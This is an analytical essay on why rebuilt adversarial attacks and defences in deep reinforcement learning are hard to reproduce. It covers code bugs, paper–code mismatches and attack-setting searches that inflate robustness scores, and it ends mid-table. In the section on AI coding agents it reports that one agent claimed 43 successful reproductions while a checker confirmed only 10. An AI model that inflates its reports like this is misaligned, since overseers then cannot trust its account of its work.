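Mistakes in a rebuilt attack do not cancel out on average. Write J(π, ν) for the expected return of a policy π under an attacker ν. The policy's true robustness is its return under the worst attacker allowed by the budget:

J*(π) = min over ν of J(π, ν)

A real team never has that worst attacker, only the attack ν̂ that it managed to build. Since ν̂ is one of the allowed attackers,

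J(π, ν̂) ≥ J*(π)

The return measured under attack is an upper bound on the agent's worst-case return, apart from noise from the limited number of episodes. A bug that weakens the attack raises this bound and makes the defence look better.

A bug can make an attack too strong only if the attack breaks its constraints, for example by exceeding ε. One line of code that records the largest change at each step would catch that. No such check exists for an attack that is too weak. If the attacked agent still earns a reward of 4,500, it may be robust, or the gradient may have been zero throughout, and the program prints the same number without an error in both cases.

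The team can first try its attack on an undefended agent that a published attack is known to defeat. This would reveal a search that is stuck at its starting point, but it wouldn't show that the attack is strong enough for the defended agent, because settings that work against one agent often fail against another.

When a team rebuilds somebody else's defence for comparison, a mistake can make the rival method look weak. Henderson and colleagues sensibly recommended that any rebuilt baseline match the results of the original code, but matching the return without an attack doesn't show that a rebuilt defence is faithful to the original. Andam's team rebuilt five existing defences and compared them with its new method, Advis. The team's version of WocaR-RL had the highest return of all six on Walker2d without an attack, 6,403, and the lowest under the strongest attack, 185. It also came last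 under attack on the other two robots, while Advis came first on all three.

WocaR-RL may really be as fragile as its low score suggests. The team that rebuilt it searched for good settings for every method and attacked each with the same large set of adversaries, so the comparison was more careful than most. The team also tested each method without an extra penalty that earlier researchers had added to some of them. This isolates what each idea contributes, but the rebuilt agents differ slightly from those in the original papers. A low score could come from the idea, the missing penalty or a mistake in the new code, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

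The same team left out another defence, ACoE, because it hadn't converged after 2 million training steps, the limit for every method. Omitting it was fairer than reporting a poor score, but readers can't tell whether ACoE needs longer training or different settings.

A weakly rebuilt attack makes a researcher's new defence look stronger, and a weakly rebuilt older defence makes the improvement look larger. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to look for bugs when their own method does badly and stop looking when it does well. The two mistakes can also be harder to notice when both occur, because a weak attack on a badly rebuilt defence may happen to give the published return.

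### How often rebuilding succeeds

The best-known figures on reimplementing machine-learning papers come from *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), in which Raff reports trying to implement 255 papers, published from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted an attempt as successful if he could confirm at least 75% of the paper's claims with his own code. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

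For 50 papers, Raff also wrote to the authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, which is the 85% that Hicsonmez and colleagues quote, and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. That gap is far too large to be luck, but the replies may not explain all of it. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, and Raff notes that a reply may have made him try harder. He probably wrote mostly when he was stuck, since he reproduced 46% of these 50 papers and 68% of the other 205.

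Raff's 63.5% success rate is probably too high for attacks on deep RL. He chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing, and some described famous algorithms that were also explained in lecture notes. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded, so the count omits any difficult paper he gave up on and then looked up the code for. He never succeeded with a paper that needed a computing cluster, and Andam's team tested its defences at that scale. His attempts ended in 2017, when research on observation attacks in deep RL began, so his sample can contain very little of it.

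In the study, papers that stated their settings were much more likely to be reproduced. Releasing code made no significant difference when the person reproducing the work didn't use it (p = 0.213), so a public repository doesn't indicate that the paper is sufficient on its own. Raff recalled the usual obstacles as unclear notation, a missing step, gradients left out of the paper, and "minor" details that turned out to matter. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

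### Whether AI agents make missing code matter less

AI coding agents can now do much of the work of rebuilding an attack or defence from its paper. They read the paper, write the code, run it and fix errors, and they keep trying after repeated failures. Recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, a test in which an agent reruns released code that the test's designers had confirmed to be reproducible. Ordinary research code is harder, and Heye and colleagues found that their agent could set up 28% of the security artifacts that human evaluators had managed to run.

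*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much missing code matters. The study took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and chose one published result from each. Four AI agents then tried to reproduce those results with whatever each paper's authors had released. A separate model checked the logs so that an agent could not pass by copying the number from the paper.

| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
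|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code, though the data were public | 33 | 15% |

Across all four agents, only 13 of 132 attempts without code succeeded. This rate probably understates what the best agents can do, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money and gave each agent one attempt per paper. No human attempted the same tasks. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but did not reproduce the published number, and the researchers can't say whether the agent, the random seed or an error in the original paper caused the difference.

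Unsuccessful runs used 29% of their budget on average, so the agents didn't fail for lack of computing time. Their most common process error was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 runs, 38 of them on papers without code. An unchecked mistake is especially harmful in a rebuilt attack, because it makes the defence look good. The agents' own reports were little help. One agent claimed 43 successes, but the checker confirmed 10 of its runs.

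Giving agents more structure seems to help. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) gives the agent a permanent workspace and automatic checks instead of relying on instructions alone, and reaches the favourable conclusion in its title. Its evidence is twelve runs on four papers, which include well-known work from 2016 and 2017 on finding and solving physical equations. The agents may well have seen code for that work in training. The successful *RECLAIM* runs also suggest that checking helps. When an agent had to rebuild a method, it tested the new part against a figure in the paper before starting the resource-intensive experiment.

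Some of the information missing from a paper can be recovered. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) sorts a paper's unstated decisions by where a reader could find them. Some are in the code of related papers. Someone rebuilding WocaR-RL, for instance, could look at the 2021 defence that its code extends. Others are conventions, such as rescaling a robot's observations, that become clear from reading many implementations. A third group appears only when the code runs, for example when a training log shows that learning has stopped. An agent with internet access and computing power can use all three sources.

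An agent working from the paper alone can't recover facts that exist only on the authors' computers. If the authors tried 200 adversary settings and reported the worst result without listing the settings, the agent can run its own search but can't repeat theirs. It can't work out which training run they chose to report, or find a bug that affected their reported result but left no trace in the paper. Most importantly, it can't recreate the original victim's weights, however many new victims it trains.

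A team can show that a type of defence is weak without the original attack. Every allowed attack gives an upper bound on the defence's worst-case return, so any attack that stays within ε and lowers the return is evidence, wherever its settings came from. AI agents are well suited to searching for such attacks, and *RECLAIM*'s attempts cost about $12 each. The team still needs the original trained agent to confirm that it kept a return of 4,000 under attack.

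## When released code is faulty or differs from the paper

With the original code, a second team doesn't have to guess what the paper left out. But the code may contain a bug or differ from the paper's description. Running it reproduces the fault too, so someone has to compare the code with the paper to find it.

Andam and colleagues did this in September 2026 for five defences against observation attacks, while rewriting them for their own library, advrl.

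- SA-Reg, the defence that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, penalises a policy for changing its behaviour when the observation shifts within the budget.
- Radial trains the policy on a pessimistic loss, calculated as if an attacker had made good actions as unlikely, and bad actions as likely, as the budget allows.
- SA-ATLA, the 2021 defence by Zhang's team, alternates between training the agent and training an adversary that alters its observations.
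- PA-ATLA does the same with the PA-AD attack, whose adversary picks an action for the victim.
- WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate how badly each action could turn out under attack, and steers the policy towards actions that remain good.

The chain of borrowed code mentioned earlier runs from SA-Reg to SA-ATLA to WocaR-RL. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge the first borrowing in the SA-ATLA repository, *ATLA robust RL*. According to Andam's team, by the time of WocaR-RL a single file, agent.py, contained several defences as well as the code for attacking them.

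Building on existing code is a sensible way to compare defences because it removes variation between implementations, but a mistake in the first repository spreads to the later ones.

### The bug in SA-Reg

SA-Reg's penalty is the largest change that an attacker could cause in the policy's behaviour. For a policy that outputs an average action μ(s), with some random variation around it, the penalty is the maximum of

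R(s̃) = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(s̃) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

over every s̃ within the budget. On Walker2d, μᵢ is the average torque at joint i and σᵢ is its standard deviation. The code has to search for the worst s̃ again for each observation in a training batch. If it starts at the true observation, it meets the same zero gradient as an attack that starts there.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every gradient step:

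s̃ₖ₊₁ = Π( s̃ₖ + η∇R(s̃ₖ) + √(2η/β) · ζ ), starting from s̃₀ = s

Here ζ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each coordinate, a larger β means less noise, and Π is the clipping step from PGD. The step size η is the current budget divided by the number of steps. Training raises the budget gradually from zero, so η is tiny at first. On the first step the gradient term is zero, so only the noise moves the search away from its starting point.

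Andam and colleagues report that the released code scales this noise wrongly. With c for the extra factor, the faulty update is

s̃ₖ₊₁ = Π( s̃ₖ + η∇R(s̃ₖ) + c · √(2η/β) · ζ )

They explain that this makes the search's steps very small early in training, so SGLD becomes almost the same as ordinary gradient search, which can't leave a point where the gradient is zero.

An invented example with a single input shows how much the noise matters. Suppose the budget has reached 0.001, the search takes ten steps, and β is 20,000. Then η is 0.0001, and the noise term is √(2 × 0.0001 / 20,000) × ζ, or 0.0001 × ζ. If the first draw of ζ is 1, the correct search moves by 0.0001, a tenth of the budget.

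Suppose, for illustration, that c equals η. The faulty search moves by 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or one hundred-thousandth of the budget. Close to the starting point, the gradient is proportional to the distance already moved, so the faulty search's gradient is also 10,000 times smaller on the second step. After ten steps, the search has found almost no change in the policy's behaviour, and the penalty is close to zero.

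The program gives no warning, because a perfectly robust policy would also produce a penalty near zero. SA-Reg's code can expose the problem by using convex relaxation instead, which calculates limits on the network's output for all permitted observations at once. The resulting penalty can be too high but never too low. A search can only give a penalty that is too low, since it tries a limited number of observations, so the true maximum lies between the two.

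Andam's team compared these estimates during training and found that ten steps of SGLD gave a far lower estimate than the convex relaxation. Part of that gap may be due to the looseness of the relaxation. However, one step of a third method, power iteration, gave a better estimate than ten steps of SGLD. Power iteration starts in a random direction, so it doesn't get stuck at the true observation.

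### How much the bug mattered

The audit's main text reports the bug in all the other codebases, and according to its appendix, most of them were built on SA-Reg's. A codebase can contain the faulty function without all its published results depending on it, because an agent trained with convex relaxation never uses SGLD. The SA-Reg agents in the SA-ATLA repository have "convex" in their file names, so the bug probably didn't weaken the baseline that SA-ATLA was compared with.

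The 2020 experiments trained SA-Reg agents with both methods. This table gives each agent's average return under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | No defence | SA-Reg with SGLD | SA-Reg with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 734 | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 914 | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 884 | 6,074 | 4,690 |

The SGLD agents did better than the undefended ones on all three robots, and better than the agents trained without the faulty search. If the released code is the code that produced these results, the bug can't have made the defence useless. A corrected search might have done better, but nobody has published that comparison.

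Zhang, Chen and colleagues also released *SA DDPG*, which applies the same defence to another training algorithm and builds on a different team's code. With this code, under the strongest attack, SGLD beat convex relaxation on Hopper (1,609 to 1,202) but lost on Walker2d (1,210 to 1,986). Andam's team doesn't say whether this repository has the bug.

The small budget early in training is another reason to doubt that the failure did much harm. For small perturbations, the largest possible penalty grows roughly with the square of the budget. At a budget of 0.001, it is about 2,500 times smaller than at 0.05, the full budget for Walker2d, so even a perfect search would have added little to the loss at that stage. The bug would matter more if the search still failed near the full budget, but the audit describes the problem only for early training.

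The same mistake would be more worrying in an attack. Maximal action difference, a standard attack, can use SGLD to search for the observation that maximises R. A weak search during an attack makes every agent look more robust than it is, whereas during training it produces a weaker defence, so the published score understates what the method can do. Andam and colleagues report the bug only in training, but anyone who reuses the attack code should check that code too.

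Zhang's team had itself found an error in an earlier attack, which used a critic to find an observation that would lead the agent to a low-value action. The formula calculated the action's value in the altered state shown to the agent, when it should have used the robot's true state. The corrected attack was more successful.

Nobody seems to have fixed the SA-ATLA repository before the audit. In March 2025, RepositoryStats' statistics page for it, *huanzhang12 / ATLA_robust_RL*, listed three commits (saved changes), the last of them four years old, and 12 forks (copies that other people can develop separately). A fix to the original wouldn't reach those forks unless their owners added it. The original researchers don't appear to have replied publicly to the audit, but they have had only a few months.

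### Differences between papers and code

Some differences between code and paper are harmless. SA-Reg's theory gives an upper limit on how much return an attacker can remove, based on the largest change in behaviour in any state. The code instead uses the average change over the states the agent visited. The 2020 paper disclosed this substitution, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper by the auditors, proves that a limit based on the average also holds.

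The companion paper also corrects a constant in the original theorem. With γ for the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, the two versions are

original: 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

corrected: 2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)²

where R now means the reward. At the common value γ = 0.99, these come to 19,802 and 20,000 times the largest reward, a difference of 1%. The SA-Reg loss doesn't contain this constant anyway, because researchers choose the weight of the penalty by trial and error.

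The mismatch in Radial may be no more serious than the previous one, though it looks worse. PPO divides the current policy's probability of taking a recorded action by its probability of taking that action when it collected the data. This ratio is r, and the action's advantage, A, is how much better it turned out than expected. PPO maximises the smaller of rA and clip(r)A, where clip keeps the ratio close to 1.

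In Radial's paper, the robust loss replaces the probability ratio r with the worst ratio an attacker could cause. This is the lowest possible ratio, r⁻, when the action's advantage A is positive, and the highest, r⁺, when A is negative. Andam's team found that the code instead takes the smallest of six quantities: rA, r⁻A, r⁺A, and the clipped version of each.

If r⁻ and r⁺ really are the lowest and highest possible ratios, the two formulas always agree. For a good action with A = 2, ratios of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4, and clipping to between 0.8 and 1.2, the paper's formula gives the smaller of 1.4 and 1.6, which is 1.4. The code considers four more values, but all are at least 2, so it also gives 1.4. For a bad action, the terms with r⁺ are always the smallest, so the formulas agree again.

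The difference would be real if the code calculated r⁻ and r⁺ some other way, for example from the lower and upper limits on the average action, which don't always correspond to the lowest and highest probabilities. Andam and colleagues don't define the two ratios in enough detail to settle this, so a reader would have to check Radial's code.

Radial's code also weights the losses in an unusual way. Most defences of this type add κ times the robust loss to the ordinary loss. Radial's code uses

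κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (robust loss)

Setting κ = 0.1 gives the robust loss nine times the weight of the ordinary loss in Radial's formula, but only a tenth of its weight in the usual one. A team that copied the value into the wrong formula would train a very different agent.

WocaR-RL's code leaves out part of the published method. The paper gives each state a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

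where V(s) is the return the agent expects from the state and Q(s, a) is the estimated worst-case return after action a. The weight is large when a bad action would be disastrous, as when a robot is close to falling, so that the policy learns to be most consistent in those states. Andam's team found that the code never applies these weights.

The code also fixes ε at 0.01 when it computes which actions an attacker could induce. The usual budgets for Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah range from 0.05 to 0.15, so the network that estimates worst-case returns is trained for an attacker with a budget 5 to 15 times smaller. This may have been deliberate, because the code calculates the range of possible actions with a method that takes little computation but tends to overestimate the range, and a smaller ε partly compensates for that. Either way, a team working from the paper with the full budget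 would train that network differently.

PA-ATLA's researchers attacked robots that take continuous actions using a formula that, according to the audit, their paper recommended for discrete actions. Andam's team replaced the formula in advrl.

### What the audit leaves open

Andam and colleagues proposed a competing defence, Advis, in the same paper, so they stood to gain from finding faults in earlier work. That is a reason to check their findings, which anyone can do because the original code is public. Unreleased code can't be checked this way, so the list of faults doesn't show that these five teams were unusually careless.

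The team's commands and timing results indicate that it trained its SA-Reg baseline with convex relaxation, which the bug can't affect, so the bug didn't make the team's own method look better. For the same reason, the main results can't show how much harm the bug did. Measuring that would require training agents with the faulty and corrected searches, using the same settings and seeds, and attacking both groups in the same way. The audit includes no such test for the bug or for any of the other mismatches.

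Comparing old and new scores doesn't show what caused the differences. Under the strongest attack, SA-Reg with convex relaxation had a return of 1,224 on Hopper in the 2020 experiments and 1,129 in those by Andam's team. On Walker2d, the return fell from 2,076 to 401. The newer experiments used rewritten code, a later version of the simulator and many more attackers, and any of these could explain the drop.

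Even the original team's figures vary. In the 2021 repository, Zhang and colleagues list a return under attack of 2,908 for SA-Reg on Walker2d, which is higher than their earlier figure. The agent's return without an attack was 4,486.6 in both years, so this was probably the same agent, and the later attacks did less damage to it.

The auditors also changed the defences as they rewrote them. Unlike the original code, their version raised the budget gradually when training SA-ATLA agents, which they considered important for convergence. In WocaR-RL, they replaced a fixed budget of 0.01 with one that rises to its full value. The larger budget could have contributed to WocaR-RL's last place under attack, for example by making the estimates of worst-case returns too pessimistic to be useful.

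It is also unclear whether restoring the missing weights affected WocaR-RL's scores. The weights multiply only an SA-Reg penalty inside WocaR-RL, and the team says it tested the other methods without adding SA-Reg. If the team also removed the penalty from WocaR-RL, restoring the weights would have had no effect.

Advis also received more tuning. The listed settings allow 135 combinations for Advis, compared with at most 72 for SA-Reg. Advis collected data from five copies of the environment at once, while the other methods used two, although all trained for the same total number of steps. These differences make the comparison less even than it looks, though they don't prove that the ranking is wrong.

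The audit paper's own list of three learning rates for the adversaries in SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA contains 0.0001 twice, so readers can't tell whether the team tried two values or mistyped the third. The team's experiment records should show which.

### Checkpoints that need an old simulator

Code can also match its paper and still be hard to use a few years later. The SA-ATLA repository is unusually complete, with trained agents for every setting in the paper, the adversaries that attack them, and scripts that search through 216 adversary configurations. But users have to install version 1.5 of the MuJoCo simulator, and the agents are for version 2 of the robot environments, which nobody maintains any longer.

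Loading an agent also requires the repository's own test script and the right configuration file. According to the instructions, users must include a switch that turns off random actions during evaluation. A team that wrote its own loading code and left random actions on would measure a different policy, even with the correct weights.

A team could copy the weights and normalisation statistics into a current version of Walker2d, but the friction of the right foot has changed, so a low return might come from the attack or from the new friction. To repeat the original measurement, the team has to rebuild the old software.

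*SA DDPG* also needs MuJoCo 1.5, and *implementation matters*, a collection of PPO and TRPO code, needs version 2 of Humanoid and an older interface to the simulator.

The problem also occurs outside security research. Huang and colleagues, who compiled Open RL Benchmark, describe a team that wanted to compare its software with IMPALA, a well-known system for training agents on many machines. The original IMPALA code was public but no longer maintained, and the raw results weren't available, so the team ran two later implementations by other groups instead.

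### The case of ACoE

ACoE, the defence that Andam's team left out because it hadn't converged within 2 million training steps, shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure even when code is public. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) introduced it in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*. The error in the title is

V(s) − U(b)

where V is the return that a policy expects without an attacker and U is the return it expects with one. An agent under attack can't be sure of the true state, so U depends on a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state the robot might really be in. During training, the method subtracts an estimate of this error from each action's advantage, so actions that leave the agent exposed become less attractive.

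Belaire and colleagues reported that ACoE clearly outperformed earlier defences, including Radial and WocaR-RL, on simulated robots, Atari games and a driving task. The paper's abstract links to their code.

The auditors' limit of 2 million steps seems reasonable. Belaire and colleagues criticise defences that train against an adversary for being slow, citing PA-ATLA's 2 million steps on HalfCheetah, and say that WocaR-RL needs less than 40% as many. They probably didn't expect their own method to need far more than 2 million.

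But Andam's team doesn't say whether it ran the released code or wrote its own version, and advrl's list of defences doesn't include ACoE. ACoE needs two extra networks, one to estimate the error and one to predict rewards in nearby states, so a new version would have more places for mistakes. The newer simulator or unsuitable settings could also have prevented ACoE from learning.

The released code makes it possible to narrow down the cause. A team could first run it with the original settings and simulator. If ACoE converged, the team could switch to the new simulator, the smaller network and the auditors' settings one at a time until it stopped converging. If it didn't converge in the original setup, the problem would lie in the released code, the instructions or the published result.

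## How undisclosed attack settings make defences look stronger

Even a team that has the original agent, the right simulator and code that matches the paper must choose attacks and their settings to measure the agent's robustness. The strongest observation attacks use networks that the team has to train itself, and that training can fail, just as the agent's can. A failed attack leaves the agent's return high, so badly chosen settings make a defence look strong.

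### The three learned attacks

Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues published alongside SA-Reg in 2020, is the attack guided by a newly trained critic. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return that the victim will collect after taking action a in state s. It learns from recordings of the victim by minimising

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The terms with r make the estimates consistent from one step to the next. The terms with λ penalise a critic whose estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, because its gradient would point the attack in a useless direction. The attack then takes gradient steps towards an observation s̃ that makes Q(s, π(s̃)) as low as possible.

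Zhang and colleagues say in the instructions for their released code that training the critic takes only a few minutes. They advise testers to check that the critic's error has fallen close to zero, because the default learning rate may not suit an environment with larger rewards.

SA-RL, the learned adversary from 2021, is a policy that outputs a change to every observed value. Training it requires separate learning rates for its policy and value networks, plus the other settings of the training algorithm, usually PPO. On Ant, it must output 111 numbers at every step.

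Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, simplified that task with PA-AD, in which the adversary picks only an action for the victim and a gradient step finds the observation. On a robot like Ant, the adversary then has far fewer numbers to choose, so it learns faster. Against an undefended Ant agent, SA-RL reduced the return to −872 and PA-AD to −2,580. On HalfCheetah, however, SA-RL did more damage. PA-AD also needs the victim's weights, but SA-RL does not.

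Andam and colleagues published the values that they tried for all three attacks:

| Attack | Settings searched (number of values) | Combinations | Attackers, with three seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | Learning rate (6), weight λ (6), speed at which a second copy of the critic follows the first (4) | 144 | 432 |
| SA-RL | Two learning rates (5 each), bonus for varied perturbations (2), initial spread of perturbations (2), whether to squash the output (2) | 200 | 600 |
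| PA-AD | Two learning rates (6 each), bonus for varied actions (3), activation function (2), PPO's clipping range (2) | 432 | 1,296 |

### How the search determines the score

A defence's score is usually the victim's return under the strongest attack that the testers found. If they tried attackers ν₁ to νₖ, the score is

min over i of J(π, νᵢ)

Apart from noise, testing a defence against an extra attacker can only reduce the lowest return found or leave it unchanged. A lowest return of 3,000 after 30 attackers is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same return after 300.

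Sun and colleagues showed how much the search for attack settings can matter. They tried 216 combinations of settings for SA-RL on an undefended Walker2d agent, which had a return of 4,472 without an attack. Only one combination cut the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. With PA-AD, about 10% of combinations cut the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% cut it to between 1,000 and 2,000.

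A tester who picked 30 of those SA-RL combinations at random would have had a one-in-seven chance of including the one that worked. Ten random PA-AD combinations would have had about an 89% chance of including at least one that reduced the return below 2,000. Sun's team was promoting PA-AD and chose the range of settings, so a different range might have suited SA-RL better. Even so, most of the SA-RL attackers would have made an agent with no defence look robust.

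A reader therefore needs to know how many attackers the testers trained and which settings they tried, details that papers often omit. Sun's team, for example, trained 50 PA-AD attackers per robot agent and named the settings it varied, but its description of the attack doesn't list the values used.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues gave more detail, reporting that they trained 30 Robust Sarsa critics and 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries for each agent, with learning rates between 0.3 and 3 times those used to train the agent or its training adversary. They warn in a repository comment that the 216 configurations in their search script are for Ant, and that other environments will typically need a different set.

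### Why one set of attackers isn't enough

Testers might hope to find strong settings once and reuse them on every new defence. Andam and colleagues tested this by attacking six defences with the same 432 PA-AD configurations. For each defence they listed the strongest 5%, or about 22 configurations, and then measured how much each pair of lists overlapped using the Jaccard similarity:

number of configurations on both lists ÷ number on at least one list

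Two lists of 22 configurations with four in common would score 4/40, or 0.1. The overlap was low, and Andam's team concluded that testers must tune the attack separately for each defence.

Low overlap could make the problem look worse than it is. If 60 configurations were almost equally damaging, chance would decide which 22 made the list. A configuration that ranked fifth against one defence and thirtieth against another might work well against both. A more direct test would measure how much a defence's score rises when testers use only the configurations that worked best against another defence.

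In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences for image classifiers with attacks tailored to each one, although the defences' creators had tried to test against tailored attacks themselves. Tuning attacks takes more computation in deep RL because each new setting of a learned attack requires another training run.

Andam's team attacked each agent with 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. This comparison overstates the increase because the 2,328 attackers came from 776 combinations of settings, each trained with three seeds. For SA-RL, the team tried 200 combinations, no more than the top of the range Zhang's team had reported five years earlier. Extra seeds still help because an adversary can fail to learn through bad luck.

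Using several types of attack may matter as much as using many settings. The team reported the worst result for each of 18 agents, covering six defences on three robots. Robust Sarsa, the oldest attack, was the strongest against 10 agents, SA-RL against 7 and PA-AD against 1, even though the team used three times as many attackers for PA-AD as for Robust Sarsa. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA kept a return of 4,701 under SA-RL and 3,737 under PA-AD, but 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. A team that used only the two newer attacks would have reported a worst return more than twice as high.

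PA-AD has become a common test of new defences. When Belaire and colleagues tested ACoE, for instance, they chose PA-AD as an example of an attacker that plans ahead.

### Comparing old scores with new ones

The scores that Andam's team measured are often far below the published ones. The lowest was for WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah, where the return fell from 5,666 without an attack to −89 at worst, so the robot made no useful progress. This table compares the team's results for three other defences with those their inventors published. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under attack.

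| Defence | Robot | Original team | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | HalfCheetah | 3,632 → 3,028 | 4,903 → 3,796 |
| SA-Reg | Walker2d | 4,487 → 2,076 | 6,129 → 401 |
| SA-ATLA | Hopper | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,261 → 869 |
| SA-ATLA | HalfCheetah | 6,157 → 4,806 | 5,401 → 343 |
| SA-ATLA | Walker2d | 3,842 → 3,239 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | Hopper | 3,449 → 1,529 | 3,106 → 615 |
| PA-ATLA | HalfCheetah | 6,289 → 3,840 | 4,294 → 1,934 |
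| PA-ATLA | Walker2d | 4,178 → 2,248 | 5,781 → 1,624 |

These falls can't all be attributed to the larger search, because the agents, the simulator version and the defences' code were also new. The new Walker2d agents are much faster than the old ones, so they are clearly different victims. On HalfCheetah, SA-Reg's score under attack rose from 3,028 to 3,796 despite the larger search. Trying more attackers can't make a fixed agent more robust, so some of the difference must come from the agent, the simulator or the attack code.

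The SA-ATLA agents also differ in design. The original team's best version had a network with memory and included SA-Reg's penalty, while Andam's version had neither. Zhang and colleagues tested a version without either feature in 2021, and its worst returns were 976 on Hopper, 2,170 on HalfCheetah and 2,213 on Walker2d. The plainer design therefore accounts for almost all of the fall on Hopper and more than half of the fall on HalfCheetah, but only about a third on Walker2d.

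The teams also averaged their results differently. The original teams used the ordinary mean of 50 episodes, while Andam's team used 1,000 episodes and took the interquartile mean, which excludes the best and worst quarters. For SA-Reg on Walker2d, the interquartile mean was 401 but the standard deviation was 2,097, so some episodes must have scored much higher.

Suppose the robot had a return of 6,000 in a sixth of the episodes and 400 in the rest. The standard deviation would be about 2,090, close to the reported one. The interquartile mean would be 400, but the ordinary mean would be 1,333. Some of the fall from 2,076 may therefore come from using a different kind of average.

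### Minimum return and conditional value at risk

Testers who run hundreds of attackers must decide how to summarise the results. In an invented example, ten attackers test two agents. Nine leave Agent A with a return of 4,500, but one reduces it to 200. Agent B's returns are 3,000, 3,100, 3,200, 3,300 and 3,400, each under two attackers.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 4,070 | 3,200 |
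| Median | 4,500 | 3,200 |
| Mean of the worst five | 3,640 | 3,080 |
| Mean of the worst two | 2,350 | 3,000 |
| Minimum | 200 | 3,000 |

Agent A has the better mean and median, but a real attacker would use the attack that works, so Agent B is the better choice if safety matters.

The averages of the worst five and worst two are examples of conditional value at risk (CVaR). With the returns sorted from lowest to highest, R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ … ≤ Rₙ, the formula is

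CVaR_α = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m, where m = αn

In the table, α is 0.5 for the worst five attackers and 0.2 for the worst two. A smaller α puts more weight on rare, very bad outcomes.

The choice of measure also affects which defence looks stronger in real comparisons. Sun and colleagues highlighted the agents with the highest average return across five attacks, one of which was random noise. On Walker2d, SA-Reg had a higher average than SA-ATLA (3,259 against 3,178) but a lower minimum (1,042 against 1,224). In the experiments by Andam and colleagues, Advis beat SA-Reg on Walker2d when the measure covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but SA-Reg beat Advis when it covered a larger share.

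CVaR depends on how many ineffective attackers the testers included, which makes disclosure especially important. If ten more attackers each left Agent A with 4,500, the worst 20% would contain four attackers instead of two, and their average would rise from 2,350 to 3,425. The minimum would still be 200. Without the full list of settings, a reader can't tell whether a high CVaR reflects a robust agent or a poor search.

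The minimum is more sensitive to chance. Suppose 200 attackers are equally strong and the victim's return has a standard deviation of 1,000 between episodes. If the testers run 50 episodes per attacker, the lowest of the 200 averages will typically be about 390 points below the true value. With 2,328 attackers and 1,000 episodes each, the gap shrinks to about 110 points. Testers can remove this bias by running the attacker with the lowest average again on new episodes.

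### What a thorough search costs

Andam and colleagues spent about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment on attacks, excluding the time spent training the defences and choosing their settings. That is about 1,400 CPU-hours per defence, which a 64-core server could complete in less than a day. At an assumed 5 cents per CPU-hour, this would cost about $70.

A university group could do this for its own paper, and so could a team that seriously doubted someone else's. A volunteer reviewer with an eight-core laptop would need a week to test one defence on one robot. Larger tasks quickly become impractical. Sun's team took 4.88 hours on a graphics card to train one SA-RL adversary for Ant, so a search of 216 settings would take about 44 days on that card.

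Testers can save some of this time by screening out weak agents first. Andam's team attacked each candidate with 20 randomly chosen attackers and dropped the agents that failed. Surviving so few attackers doesn't show that an agent is robust.

Random search also gives a rough answer sooner than a full grid search. When the team attacked PA-ATLA using up to 56 random settings for Robust Sarsa, the results came closer to the full grid's as the number of settings increased, but the team never found a stronger attack than the grid had. The grid had only 144 combinations, so 56 trials would be more than a third of the work.

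### What released agents make possible

If the original agent is available, researchers can test it with a new attack without changing anything else. The history of SA-Reg and SA-ATLA shows how useful this is, although the papers don't always make clear which agents were attacked.

Zhang and colleagues retested SA-Reg with SA-RL in 2021. They trained 21 agents per setup that year, which suggests they tested new agents. But the SA-Reg agent for Walker2d was probably the original, since its return without an attack hadn't changed. The Hopper agent was probably the original too, since its average returns without an attack in the two tests were within a point of each other.

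On Hopper, SA-RL reduced SA-Reg's worst return from 1,224 to 1,076. The Walker2d results are harder to explain. Under Robust Sarsa, the agent's return was 2,168 in 2020 but 3,808 in 2021, although the team says it used the same 30 settings. Variation between episodes is much too small to explain a gap of 1,640. The critics may have trained less successfully the second time, or something in the code or simulator may have changed.

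Sun and colleagues then attacked SA-Reg and SA-ATLA with PA-AD. They state that their undefended robot agents came from Zhang's team, but don't directly state where the defended ones came from. All eight returns without an attack match those from 2021, as do the results for Robust Sarsa and SA-RL. Sun's team therefore probably copied the older results and ran only PA-AD on the released agents. This table shows the lowest return before and after the PA-AD test.

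| Robot | SA-Reg | SA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|
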